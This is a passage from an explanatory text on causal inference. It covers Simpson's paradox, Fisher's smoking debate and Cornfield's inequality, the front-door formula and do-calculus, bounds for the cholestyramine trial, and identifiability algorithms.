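The joint probability becomes P(x) × P(z | x) × P(y | x, z). Setting the treatment deletes P(x), and adding up over the sizes leaves

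Σ P(y | x, z) P(z | x) = P(y | x).

The raw success rates, 78.0% for open surgery and 82.6% for keyhole surgery, now give the correct comparison, and keyhole surgery is better. Its drugs leave only 23% of patients with large stones, compared with 75% for the drugs given before open surgery. This more than makes up for its lower success rate with stones of each size. Adjusting for size would leave out the part of the treatment's effect that comes from changing stone size.

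The two diagrams are equivalent because each has an arrow between every pair of variables. To decide which calculation to use, we need to know when doctors measured the stones and how they chose treatments.

This also explains why the paradox seems so strange. We naturally expect a treatment that is better for both small and large stones to be better overall. On his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016), Pearl points out that this reasoning is valid only if the action doesn't change the sizes of the groups. Choosing an operation can't change how large a stone already was, so the reasoning works in the real study, but it fails in the imaginary one because the treatment moves patients from one group to the other.

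Some definitions of confounding, the distortion that adjustment is meant to remove, do not account for this difference. Charig's (1995) letter about the kidney data, *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes Steven Julious and Mark Mullee's definition, under which confounding occurs when the exposure and the outcome are both strongly associated with a third variable. Stone size meets this definition in both studies but should be adjusted for in only one of them. Pearl argues that every purely statistical definition must fail in this way, because a variable on the path from cause to effect can have the same associations as a common cause.

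### What the table can't check

The adjusted rates are correct only if adjusting for stone size blocks every back-door path between treatment and success, including any through other common causes. This assumption is doubtful. Bottou notes that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of treatment and the result. The year of treatment could also matter, since the operations took place between 1972 and 1985 and keyhole surgery was the newer method.

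It takes surprisingly little to overturn the conclusion. Suppose the treatments are equally good, and every patient is either an easy case who will recover after either operation or a hard case who will recover after neither. The following figures would produce exactly the same table:

| Stones | Type of case | Patients | Share who had open surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Easy | 315 | 26% |
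| Small | Hard | 42 | 14% |
| Large | Easy | 247 | 78% |
| Large | Hard | 96 | 74% |

In this example, doctors are slightly more likely to choose open surgery for easy cases than for hard cases with stones of the same size. Either treatment, given to everyone, would succeed in 562 of the 700 patients, or 80.3%. Real patients don't divide so neatly into two types, but the example shows that the same data are compatible with no effect, and adding more patients of the same kind would not change that.

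A randomised trial would remove the problem. Without one, researchers can measure more of the possible common causes and adjust for them as well. If they can't measure enough variables to block every back-door path, they can sometimes compute the effect with the front-door formula instead.

### Potential outcomes

Many statisticians state the same assumption without a diagram. In the potential-outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin developed from 1974, each patient has two outcomes, the one they would have after open surgery and the one they would have after keyhole surgery. The treatment's effect on that patient is the difference between the two. Each patient has only one of the treatments, so researchers can never observe both outcomes and usually try to estimate the average effect instead.

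Write Y(x) for a patient's outcome under treatment x. Besides positivity, the framework makes three assumptions:

- No interference: one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome.
- Consistency: a patient who actually had treatment x has the outcome Y(x).
- Conditional ignorability, or unconfoundedness: among patients with stones of the same size, which treatment they had is independent of their potential outcomes.

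These assumptions lead to the adjustment formula in three steps, each summed over z:

1. P(Y(x) = y) = Σ P(Y(x) = y | z) P(z), by ordinary probability.
2. This equals Σ P(Y(x) = y | x, z) P(z), by ignorability.
3. This equals Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), by consistency.

The example with easy and hard cases violates ignorability because, among patients with large stones, those who would recover after either operation are more likely to have had open surgery.

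Consistency may also fail here, because "open surgery" covers several procedures. If some work better than others, the success rate of open surgery depends on which ones the surgeons used. Setting total cholesterol involves the same kind of ambiguity, but the problem is probably less serious here because the procedures are unlikely to have opposite effects.

Ignorability holds for a set of variables exactly when adjusting for them removes the confounding. Pearl objects that ignorability is very hard to judge directly. A surgeon can probably say whether experienced colleagues perform more open operations and get better results. It is much harder to say whether, among patients with stones of the same size, the treatment they received is independent of how they would have responded to each operation. Diagrams also make errors such as M-bias easier to spot.

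Gorbach and colleagues agree about M-bias but think potential outcomes are simpler in other cases. One of their examples is the effect of partly harvesting a forest on its later growth. The sizes of four neighbouring trees are related in a way that no causal diagram of those four variables can represent. Adjusting for all four sizes still gives the correct effect, and the researcher doesn't need to know how they came to be related. A diagram can represent the four sizes as a single variable, but that works only because the relations among them don't matter for the effect.

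## Smoking and lung cancer: an effect accepted without a decisive experiment

Researchers can't adjust for a common cause that nobody has measured. In the 1950s, this was the main objection to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared about 1,500 lung cancer patients in English hospitals with a similar number of other patients, and found that the cancer patients included more smokers, and especially more heavy smokers. Nineteen studies in different countries soon had similar results. But Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, objected that these studies only repeated evidence of the same kind.

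Fisher, a leading advocate of randomisation, described the experiment that would settle whether smoking causes lung cancer. Researchers would forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and force another thousand, chosen at random, to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. He accepted that nobody could do this, but argued that without it researchers had to rule out the alternative explanations by other means before they could say that smoking was the cause.

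*The case against the cigarette*, an article published during the dispute, defines a cause of a disease as a factor whose removal would make the disease less common. In the notation of interventions, the question was whether P(cancer | do(no smoking)) is lower than P(cancer | do(smoking)).

### Fisher's two alternatives

Fisher first set out his alternatives in two letters to the *British Medical Journal*, *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957). One was that "a pre-cancerous condition with chronic inflammation" led people to smoke, so that the supposed effect was really the cause. The next year he argued that because people often light a cigarette after a small disappointment or delay, a slight inflammation that they don't consciously feel might also make them want one. Smoking could then comfort them during the fifteen or so years in which a cancer develops. Fisher wrote that taking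 away the cigarettes would be like taking a blind man's white stick.

He thought a common cause was more likely, and the obvious candidate was the genotype, a person's set of genes. Inbred strains of mice almost always differ in how often they get cancer, the age at which they get it and its type. If genes also influenced whether people smoked, smokers and non-smokers could have different rates of cancer even if smoking did no harm.

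To show that genes influence smoking, Fisher compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with non-identical twins. The German data come from *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) and the British data from *Cancer and Smoking* (1958):

| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, non-identical | 31 | 16 (52%) |
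| British women and girls, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| British women and girls, non-identical | 18 | 9 (50%) |

One critic suggested that identical twins might simply copy each other more. The British data were good evidence against this. Of the 27 identical pairs who had grown up apart, only 4 had different smoking habits, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together.

The twin data were reasonable evidence that genotype affects smoking. Fisher's explanation also required the same genes to affect lung cancer, for which he had only the general evidence from mice. Both effects had to be strong enough to account for the whole association.

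Fisher also pointed to facts that seemed to count against the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Pipe and cigar smokers had much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers. In Doll and Hill's first study, the cancer patients were less likely than the other patients to say they inhaled. Fisher argued that if smoke caused cancer by passing over the surface of the airways, inhaling should increase the risk. Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question. Fisher replied that doctors would have understood it, and complained that the later survey of British doctors left it out.

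That was a fair complaint, and the result counted against the simplest account of how smoke causes cancer. But it didn't particularly favour a shared genotype, which could explain it only if the genes that made people smoke and get cancer also made them less likely to inhale. Fisher called such extra assumptions "special pleading" when his opponents made them.

### What came first

Cohort studies, which record people's habits first and count illnesses afterwards, provide better evidence about direction than interviews with patients. In 1951, Doll and Hill asked all British doctors what they smoked. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, report on 34,440 male doctors over 20 years, during which 10,072 died. A 1994 paper with the same main title, *Mortality in relation to smoking*, extends the study to 40 years. Over that period, the death rates from lung cancer were:

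| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men per year |
|---|---|
| Never smoked | 14 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 58 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 105 |
| 15–24 cigarettes a day | 208 |
| 25 or more a day | 355 |

A cancer that appeared in 1970 can't have influenced a doctor's answer about smoking in 1951. This doesn't fully rule out Fisher's first alternative, because he proposed an undetected condition that precedes the cancer. But most smokers start in their teens or early twenties, and most lung cancers appear after 60. To have led most of these patients to smoke, the condition would have to start by their teens or early twenties and last about forty years.

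The timing of deaths is further evidence against the idea that early disease made people smoke. If it did, the smokers whose disease was most advanced at the start of a study would die first, and the association should weaken over time. Instead, it grew stronger. The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used this pattern to answer a different objection, as Zwahlen (2009) recounts in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*. Joseph Berkson, for whom the paradox about common effects is named, had argued that the way people entered the cohort studies might have created the association. Cornfield's group replied that any such distortion should also fade as a study went on.

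Fisher's second alternative is harder to test this way, because genes come before both smoking and cancer. Two of his opponents' favourite arguments were that heavy smokers had more cancer than light smokers and that people who gave up had less than people who continued. Fisher dismissed both because he thought they only restated the original association, since any theory that explained why smokers got cancer could probably explain these facts too.

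Fisher was largely right about heavy smoking, because genes that make people smoke could also make them smoke more. His argument is weaker for people who stop. In 2000, Richard Peto and colleagues estimated the risk that a British man would die of lung cancer by the age of 75 if nothing else killed him first. The risk was about 16% for men who continued to smoke, 10% for those who stopped at 60, 6% at 50, 3% at 40 and 2% at 30. Genes fixed at conception could explain this pattern only if they influenced the decade in which a man stopped smoking, and if those that made him stop earlier also protected him more from lung cancer.

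A shared genotype also can't explain why lung cancer became so much more common within a few decades, as Fisher conceded. He argued that smoking couldn't explain it either, because lung cancer was increasing faster in men although smoking had increased far more in women. His argument didn't account for how slowly lung cancer develops. Men had taken up cigarettes in large numbers decades before women did. Women's rates rose later, and by the late 1980s lung cancer was killing more American women than breast cancer was.

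### Cornfield's inequality

In 1959, Cornfield and five co-authors reviewed the evidence and answered the critics one by one. Their best-known contribution was to ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole association. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reprints their short algebraic proof.

Suppose smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and a hidden factor is responsible. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor. The risk of cancer is r₁ with the factor and r₀ without it, where r₁ is larger than r₀. The risks among smokers and non-smokers are then

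- R₁ = p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀ for smokers;
- R₀ = p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀ for non-smokers.

Multiply the second risk by p₁ and the first by p₀, and subtract. The terms with r₁ cancel, as do the terms with p₁p₀r₀, leaving

p₁R₀ − p₀R₁ = (p₁ − p₀)r₀.

The right-hand side can't be negative, so p₁R₀ is at least as large as p₀R₁. Dividing both by p₀R₀ gives

p₁/p₀ ≥ R₁/R₀.

If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the hidden factor must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers. Since no more than 100% of smokers can have it, no more than 11% of non-smokers can. Cornfield's group also cited a 60-fold risk among heavy smokers, which lowers the limit to 1.7%.

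A factor exactly nine times as common is enough only if nobody without it gets lung cancer. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk of cancer by 50. Smokers would then have

(0.9 × 50 + 0.1) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9) = 7.6

times the risk of non-smokers, which still falls short of nine.

The factor must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold, because even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did, smokers' risk would be only r₁/r₀ times as high. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) applies a stricter version of these conditions to Fisher's genotype, allowing for a gene with three forms. Hammond and Horn's American study of 187,783 men had found a risk ratio of 10.7. For genotype to explain that ratio, both the odds of smoking and the risk of cancer would have to differ at least 10.7-fold between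 genotypes, and one of them would have to differ at least 41-fold.

Schield contrasts the required ninefold difference with the ratio of about two between the percentages in Fisher's German twin data, though he notes that the two comparisons have different forms. The twin percentages are the shares of pairs whose smoking habits differ, so they don't show how common any gene is among smokers. The better criticism is that Fisher had no estimate of how much more common such a gene was among smokers than among nonsmokers. According to Schield, Fisher never replied to Cornfield's argument.

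The inequality makes plausible candidates for such a factor hard to find, according to the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, but it doesn't prove that none exists. The argument is also much weaker for small associations. In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers were 1.7 times as likely as non-smokers to die of coronary artery disease. Another study found bad temper to be 2.6 times as common among smokers, so bad temper passes this part of the test. The inequality therefore can't rule it out as easily, though this isn't evidence that bad temper explains the association.

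Ding and VanderWeele write that Cornfield's group settled the question with this approach. Zwahlen seems more accurate in saying that the group couldn't truly refute every objection but made smoking a much more likely explanation than its rivals. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, had already said that mathematical proof would never be possible. He asked instead for strong evidence against smoking and for every other main cause to be highly improbable. The tobacco industry resisted the conclusion for much longer. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* quotes British American Tobacco as saying in 2003 that the way lung cancer arises had not been "scientifically established".

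### Twins, genes and advice to stop smoking

Later researchers tested the shared-genotype theory by comparing identical twins when only one of the pair had smoked. If genes explained the association, the smoking twin should be no more likely to get lung cancer than the other. Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017), in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, followed more than 115,000 Nordic twins for a median of 28.5 years. Among identical pairs, the twin who had smoked got lung cancer at 5.4 times the rate of the twin who never had (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0). Among non-identical pairs, the rate was 5.0 times as high (3.2 to 7.9).

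A shared genotype can't explain the difference between identical twins. The two figures are also close, whereas a strong genetic common cause should make the association smaller in identical pairs. However, the confidence interval for identical twins is wide, and twins can differ in ways other than smoking, such as their jobs.

Fisher was right that some genes are associated with both smoking and lung cancer. In 2008, three research teams identified variants on chromosome 15, near genes for the receptors that respond to nicotine. Each copy of the risky version raises the odds of lung cancer by about 30%, and smokers smoke about one more cigarette a day for each copy. Both effects are far smaller than Cornfield's inequality requires. The variants also seem to have little or no effect on people who have never smoked, as expected if they act mainly by changing how people smoke or how their bodies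 respond to smoke.

The closest alternative to Fisher's experiment is to randomise advice to stop smoking. Geoffrey Rose and colleagues did this with 1,445 male smokers in the British civil service who had a high risk of heart or lung disease. The men who received advice smoked about half as much as the others over the next ten years. After 20 years, they had 11% fewer lung cancers and 7% fewer deaths from all causes, but the trial was so small that both differences could easily be due to chance.

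The larger Lung Health Study, in North America, randomised 5,887 smokers with early lung disease. About 22% of those assigned to an intensive programme stopped smoking and did not start again, compared with 5% of the others. Over 14.5 years, the annual death rate was 8.8 per 1,000 in the programme group and 10.4 per 1,000 in the other (p = 0.03). This is experimental evidence that helping people to stop smoking saves lives, but the difference in lung cancer deaths alone was not statistically significant.

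Advice to quit smoking is a soft intervention. Most people who receive it continue to smoke, and some people in the comparison group stop, so even a large effect of smoking produces a small difference between the groups. StatsChat (2013), a blog about statistics in the news, also mentions animal experiments, including one in which dogs smoked. None of these studies was decisive by itself, but together they support a causal effect, because smoking would explain all the results, while a hidden factor would require a different explanation for each.

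### Using tar to get round a hidden cause

In 1995, Pearl showed that an analyst could in principle calculate the effect of smoking without knowing anything about the hidden genotype. The method needs a measured variable on the path from smoking to cancer. Pearl used tar deposits in the lungs. Let x be smoking, m tar, y cancer and u the genotype. The diagram has two parts:

- x → m → y, the path through which smoking acts;
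- x ← u → y, the hidden common cause.

Adjusting for u would block the back-door path, but nobody has measured u. The front-door method instead calculates the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combines them.

Smoking and tar have no common cause in this diagram, so the effect of smoking on tar is the observed difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers. Tar and cancer have an unblocked back-door path, m ← x ← u → y, but it runs through smoking. Researchers can measure smoking, so adjusting for it gives the effect of tar on cancer.

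### The three rules of do-calculus

Pearl derived the formula with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The rules can sometimes turn such an expression into one that contains only observed probabilities. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) restates them. Let x, y, z and w be disjoint sets of variables, where x and w may be empty. Each rule applies only if x and w together d-separate y from z after certain arrows are removed from the diagram.

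**Rule 1: ignoring an observation.** Delete the arrows into x. If y and z are then d-separated, learning z doesn't change the probability of y:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w).

**Rule 2: exchanging an action for an observation.** Delete the arrows into x and the arrows out of z. If y and z are then d-separated, setting z and observing it give the same probability:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w).

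**Rule 3: ignoring an action.** Delete the arrows into x, and then the arrows into every variable in z that has no path of arrows to w. If y and z are then d-separated, setting z doesn't change the probability of y:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w).

The barometer illustrates all three rules. Once the air pressure is known, the reading does not help predict the storm (rule 1). Setting the pressure to low and observing that it is low give the same probability of a storm (rule 2). Pushing the needle makes no difference to the storm (rule 3).

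Rule 2 deletes the arrows out of z so that only back-door paths remain, and it requires these to be blocked, as the back-door criterion does. Rule 3 has an exception for variables in z that influence w. An intervention on z and the usual causes of z both act on z, so observing w, an effect of z, can make the intervention and those causes dependent. The arrows from the usual causes therefore have to stay in the diagram for the test.

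### Deriving the front-door formula

The derivation starts with the probability of cancer if someone sets smoking to x. Line 1 sums over the values of m, tar and no tar.

1. P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x)), by ordinary probability.
2. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of x, the only path between x and m is x ← u → y ← m, which the common effect y blocks.
3. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by rule 2. Without the arrows into x and out of m, no path connects m and y.
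4. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into x and m, no path connects x and y. In other words, once someone has set the tar, also setting smoking changes nothing.

This leaves P(y | do(m)), the effect of tar. The symbol x′ stands for the smoking habit a person actually has, as distinct from the value x in the intervention. The next sum is over both values of x′.

5. P(y | do(m)) = Σ P(y | do(m), x′) P(x′ | do(m)), by ordinary probability.
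6. P(y | do(m), x′) = P(y | m, x′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of m, the only path between m and y is the back-door path, which smoking blocks.
7. P(x′ | do(m)) = P(x′), by rule 3. Setting the tar can't change whether someone already smokes.

Substituting these results into line 1 gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

Every term on the right is an observed probability, and none of them contains u.

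### Pearl's invented figures

Pearl illustrated the formula with figures that he made up. They are not measurements of anyone, and they lead to a conclusion that is false for real smoking. Half the people smoke, and the rest of the data are:

| Group | Share with tar | Cancer rate without tar | Cancer rate with tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Smokers | 95% | 90% | 85% |

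In the raw comparison, smoking appears very harmful. The cancer rate is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 85.25% among smokers and 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.75% among non-smokers.

The front-door formula first gives the effect of tar. Half the population smokes, so smokers and non-smokers have equal weight:

- with tar, 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 45%;
- without tar, 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%.

It then combines these rates according to how often each habit leads to tar:

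- if everyone smoked, 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 45.25%;
- if nobody smoked, 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 49.75%.

Smoking therefore prevents some cancers in this imaginary population. It raises the share of people with tar by 90 percentage points, and tar lowers the risk of cancer by five points, so smoking lowers the risk by 4.5 points. Nielsen, in *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?*, describes this as a third possibility besides the two that the tobacco companies and their critics argued about. Smoking might protect people while a hidden factor harmed smokers so much that they still got more cancer than nonsmokers.

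A hypothetical gene could produce exactly these figures. Suppose 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carry it. Without tar, cancer occurs in 94.4% of carriers and 5.6% of other people, and tar lowers both rates by five points. The gene is then 19 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, well above the 8.7-fold difference in cancer rates that it has to explain. The formula gives the right answer even if nobody knows these numbers, but that doesn't make such a powerful gene any more plausible.

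### Doubts about the tar diagram

The front-door formula is valid if:

- all of smoking's effect on cancer passes through tar;
- no hidden common cause links smoking with tar;
- no hidden common cause links tar with cancer, except by a path through smoking.

It also requires positivity, so there must be some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it.

The conclusion in Pearl's example depends mainly on the first assumption. Suppose instead that there is no relevant gene and that smoking also causes cancer by a route that bypasses tar. A diagram with an extra arrow from smoking to cancer fits the same table perfectly. The raw comparison is then correct, and smoking would raise the risk of cancer from 9.75% to 85.25%.

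For real smoking, this assumption is doubtful. Cigarette smoke contains harmful gases, such as formaldehyde, as well as the sticky particles called tar. A yes-or-no measurement of tar would also miss differences in how much tar people had and how long it had been there. If heavy smokers had more tar than light smokers with the same recorded value, some of smoking's effect would seem not to go through tar. Similarly, PKC seemed to act directly on Mek in the T cells because the antibody missed some forms of Raf.

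The other assumptions are no safer. People in dirty jobs might smoke more and also breathe in soot or other particles, which would give smoking and tar a common cause. Asbestos, polluted air, or genes that affect how well the lungs clear themselves could add to deposits in the lungs and also cause cancer in other ways. Researchers could adjust for these causes if they measured them, but the front-door method is appealing because it doesn't require measuring every common cause.

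In practice, the calculation can also depend heavily on a small group. In Pearl's figures, smokers without tar make up only 2.5% of the population, yet their cancer rate has a weight of one half in the calculation for people without tar. A good intermediate variable has to respond strongly to the cause and still vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

The formula has therefore contributed little to the case against smoking, which rests mainly on the size and timing of the association, studies of twins, and the benefits of stopping. Pearl's example does show that an effect can sometimes be calculated despite a hidden common cause.

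### A test on job training

Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin (2018) compared the front-door method with an experiment in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment with Unmeasured Confounding*. The experiment was a large American study, from the late 1980s, of a job-training programme for people on low incomes. Its organisers randomly gave some applicants access to the programme and temporarily refused it to others, so the programme's effect on earnings was known. They also collected data on eligible people who never applied.

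To imitate an observational study, Glynn and Kashin excluded the applicants who had been refused. The cause, x, was signing up for the programme, the intermediate variable, m, was turning up for training, and the outcome, y, was later earnings. Motivation is a likely hidden common cause, since motivated people may be more likely to sign up and better at finding work.

The calculation is simple because people who don't sign up can't receive the training. Among those who signed up, the front-door estimate of the effect of signing up is the share who turned up multiplied by the difference in average earnings between them and those who didn't. If 60% turned up and earned $1,000 more on average, the estimate would be $600. The calculation doesn't use the people who never applied.

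Ordinary adjustment compares applicants with people who never applied, holding characteristics such as age and race constant. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl and Dana Mackenzie report that estimates made this way missed the experimental result by hundreds or thousands of dollars. The front-door estimates came much closer, especially for adult men.

They did so even though the diagram was probably wrong. Motivated applicants are presumably more likely to turn up, which gives m and y a common cause that the formula doesn't allow for. But applicants who turn up and applicants who don't may still resemble each other more than applicants resemble people who never applied. If so, the front-door estimate can have a smaller error than the estimate from adjustment. In a related paper, Glynn and Kashin estimated the remaining error from a group in which the programme should have had no effect and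 subtracted it, which brought the estimates close to the experimental result.

This is encouraging evidence from a single programme, and the researchers already had the experimental answer. Someone without that answer would have to judge whether motivation had less effect on who turned up than on who signed up, and could not tell from the earnings data alone.

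## A cholesterol drug trial: when the data do not fix the effect

Random assignment to the job-training programme did not guarantee that people turned up. Drug trials often have the same problem, because researchers can choose at random who gets a drug but can't make everyone take it. In the Lipid Research Clinics Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, an American study of men with high cholesterol, researchers gave some men the drug cholestyramine and the others a placebo. Many of the men given cholestyramine took much less than the full dose.

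Men who take their medicine carefully may also eat more carefully. The placebo group showed a sign of this, since the men who took more of the placebo had larger falls in cholesterol, although the pattern was weaker than in the drug group. A placebo contains no drug, so something else probably connected taking the doses with cholesterol. The diagram is therefore

assignment → taking the drug → cholesterol,

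with a hidden common cause of taking the drug and cholesterol. Nobody measured that cause, so researchers can't adjust for it. They also have no intermediate variable, like tar in the smoking example, for the front-door formula.

### Bounds from random assignment

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl analysed data on 337 of the men in *Bounds on Treatment Effects from Studies with Imperfect Compliance* (1997). They counted a man as having taken the drug if he took more than roughly half of the dose, and as improved if his cholesterol fell by at least 28 points. The results were:

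| Outcome | Placebo group | Drug group |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and improved | 0% | 47.3% |
| Took the drug and did not improve | 0% | 13.9% |
| Did not take the drug and improved | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Did not take the drug and did not improve | 91.9% | 31.5% |

In the drug group, 54.6% of the men improved, compared with 8.1% in the placebo group. The difference of 46.5 percentage points is a good estimate of the effect of assigning cholestyramine. It doesn't show what would happen if everyone took the drug, because 38.8% of the drug group didn't take it. Within the drug group, 77% of the men who took the drug improved, compared with 19% of those who didn't, but the hidden common cause may explain part of that gap.

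Random assignment still limits how large or small the drug's effect can be. If nobody took the drug, about 8.1% of the men would improve, as in the placebo group. If everyone took it, the 47.3% who took it and improved would still improve. The only unknown is how the drug would affect the 38.8% who did not take it. If none of them improved on the drug, the total would be 47.3%, and if all of them did, it would be 86.1%. The effect of the drug therefore lies between

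47.3 − 8.1 = 39.2 and 86.1 − 8.1 = 78.0 percentage points.

These are Balke and Pearl's bounds. They rely on the assumption that the assignment affects cholesterol only by changing whether men take the drug, which is why the other group got a placebo.

The calculation is so short because nobody in the placebo group could get cholestyramine. In other trials, some patients get the treatment even though researchers assigned them to the comparison group. Balke and Pearl's general method sorts patients by two unknown traits:

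- whether they would take the treatment always, never, only if assigned to it, or only if not assigned to it;
- whether they would improve always, never, only with the treatment, or only without it.

This gives 16 types of patient. Each percentage in the data is the sum of the shares of certain types, and the effect of the treatment is the share of patients who improve only with it minus the share who improve only without it. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the smallest and largest effects among all sets of shares that match the data.

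The effect can be as low as 39.2 points only if none of the 7.3% of men who improved without taking the drug would have improved on it, which would be odd. If we assume that cholestyramine never prevents an improvement, at least 47.3 + 7.3 = 54.6% of the men would improve if everyone took the drug, and the lower bound rises to 46.5 points.

We can get a single figure by making the stronger assumption that the drug has the same average effect on the men who took it as on those who didn't. Assigning the drug made 61.2% of the men take it and raised the improvement rate by 46.5 points, so the effect of taking it would be 46.5/0.612, or about 76 points. But the men who didn't take it may have stopped because of side effects or because it wasn't working. Levis, Bonvini and colleagues (2023) call the assumptions behind single figures like this strong and untestable.

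Dividing the men into those who took the drug and those who didn't also hides partial doses. The men counted as not taking cholestyramine improved more than twice as often as the placebo group (19% against 8.1%), perhaps because some of them took nearly half the dose. If so, the figure of 76 points is too high. The bounds are less vulnerable, provided they compare a large dose with none, because they don't depend on any assumption about why those men improved. However, "a large dose" is still an ambiguous intervention, since it covers anything from about half the dose to all of it.

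More patients would reduce the sampling error, which could move each bound by up to about nine points, but they would not remove the gap between the bounds, because it represents ignorance about the process that generated the data (Pearl, 2013). Better measurements can sometimes narrow the gap. Levis and colleagues derive bounds that also use patients' characteristics, and *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* presents methods that work without dividing an outcome such as cholesterol into a few categories.

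### Two models that agree on every observation

The data narrow the drug's effect only to a range, because models that fit the data equally well give different values for the effect. Two much simpler models prove that this can happen even with a known causal diagram and unlimited observational data.

Let U be a hidden fair coin that comes up 0 or 1, and let x copy U. In model 1, y is 1 if x and U differ and 0 if they are the same. In model 2, y is always 0. Both models fit a diagram with arrows from U to x, U to y and x to y, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

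| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed x | 0 or 1, equally often | 0 or 1, equally often |
| Observed y | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| y after someone sets x to 1 | 1 half of the time | Always 0 |

In model 1, x and U never differ without intervention, so y is never 1. Setting x to 1 breaks its connection with the coin, so U is 0 half of the time, and in those cases y is 1. No formula that uses only the diagram and the observed probabilities can be right for both models, because it would have to give two different answers for the same input.

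The proof still works if we add a little noise, so that all four combinations of x and y occur. Suppose x copies U only 90% of the time and otherwise takes the opposite value. In model 1, y is then 1 in 10% of cases, whatever the observed value of x. If we change model 2 so that y is 1 in a random 10% of cases, the two models still predict the same observations. But if someone sets x to 1, y is 1 in 50% of cases in model 1 and in 10% in model 2.

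Stability would rule out model 1, because in that model x affects y even though the two are independent. But the problem also arises with stable models. For the cholestyramine trial, there might be one model in which every man who didn't take the drug would have improved if he had taken it, and another in which none of them would have. Taking the drug is correlated with improvement in both models.

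### Identifiability

An effect is identifiable if the diagram and the available data fix it uniquely. Huang and Valtorta define this by comparing models in their 2006 conference paper, *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. P(y | do(x)) is identifiable from a diagram if any two models with that diagram and the same joint distribution over the measured variables also have the same P(y | do(x)). They require every combination of measured values to have a positive probability, which is stricter than the positivity condition for adjustment.

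A valid formula proves that an effect is identifiable, and a single pair of models like the coin models is enough to prove that it is not. The back-door and front-door criteria give a formula whenever they apply, but an effect can be identifiable when neither applies. Until 2006, someone who had tried the rules of do-calculus without success couldn't tell whether the effect was unidentifiable or the derivation was just hard to find.

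Two pairs of researchers independently closed the gap in 2006: Huang and Valtorta, and Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. Each pair produced an algorithm that returns a correct formula whenever the effect is identifiable and reports failure whenever it isn't. Shpitser and Pearl later gave a fuller account in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (2008).

### Groups linked by hidden causes

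Both algorithms build on Jin Tian and Pearl's 2002 idea of dividing the measured variables into groups. Two variables belong to the same group if a hidden common cause links them, or if a chain of such links does. In the smoking diagram, smoking and cancer form one group because the genotype affects both, and tar is a group by itself.

The joint probability is a product with one factor for each group. Each factor is the probability of that group's values if someone set all the other measured variables. With x for smoking, m for tar and y for cancer, the product is

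P(x, m, y) = P(m | x) × [P(x) P(y | x, m)].

The first factor is P(m | do(x)), and the one in square brackets is P(x, y | do(m)). Both come straight from observational data, although the genotype is hidden. An algorithm can then compute an effect in three steps:

1. Keep only y and the variables that influence it by paths that don't pass through x.
2. Divide these into groups. The effect is the product of their factors, summed over every variable except y.
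3. Find each of these factors by starting with the larger group that contained it in the full diagram. Sum over any variable in the larger group that doesn't influence the variables we want, divide what is left into groups again, and repeat until only those variables remain.

In the smoking example, step 1 keeps tar and cancer. Removing smoking leaves them in separate groups, so step 2 gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(m)), summed over m.

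We already have the factor for tar. The factor for cancer has to come from the group of smoking and cancer. Smoking affects cancer only through tar, which is now fixed, so we can sum over smoking to get Σ P(y | x′, m) P(x′). Combining the two factors gives the front-door formula, without having to choose which do-calculus rule to apply next.

The method is also fast. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, explains that a version of it never has to go back and try its steps in a different order, because each step only removes arrows, which can't make a later step impossible. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, give a limit on how many times Shpitser and Pearl's algorithm calls itself when the effect is identifiable. For ten measured variables, the limit is 102 calls.

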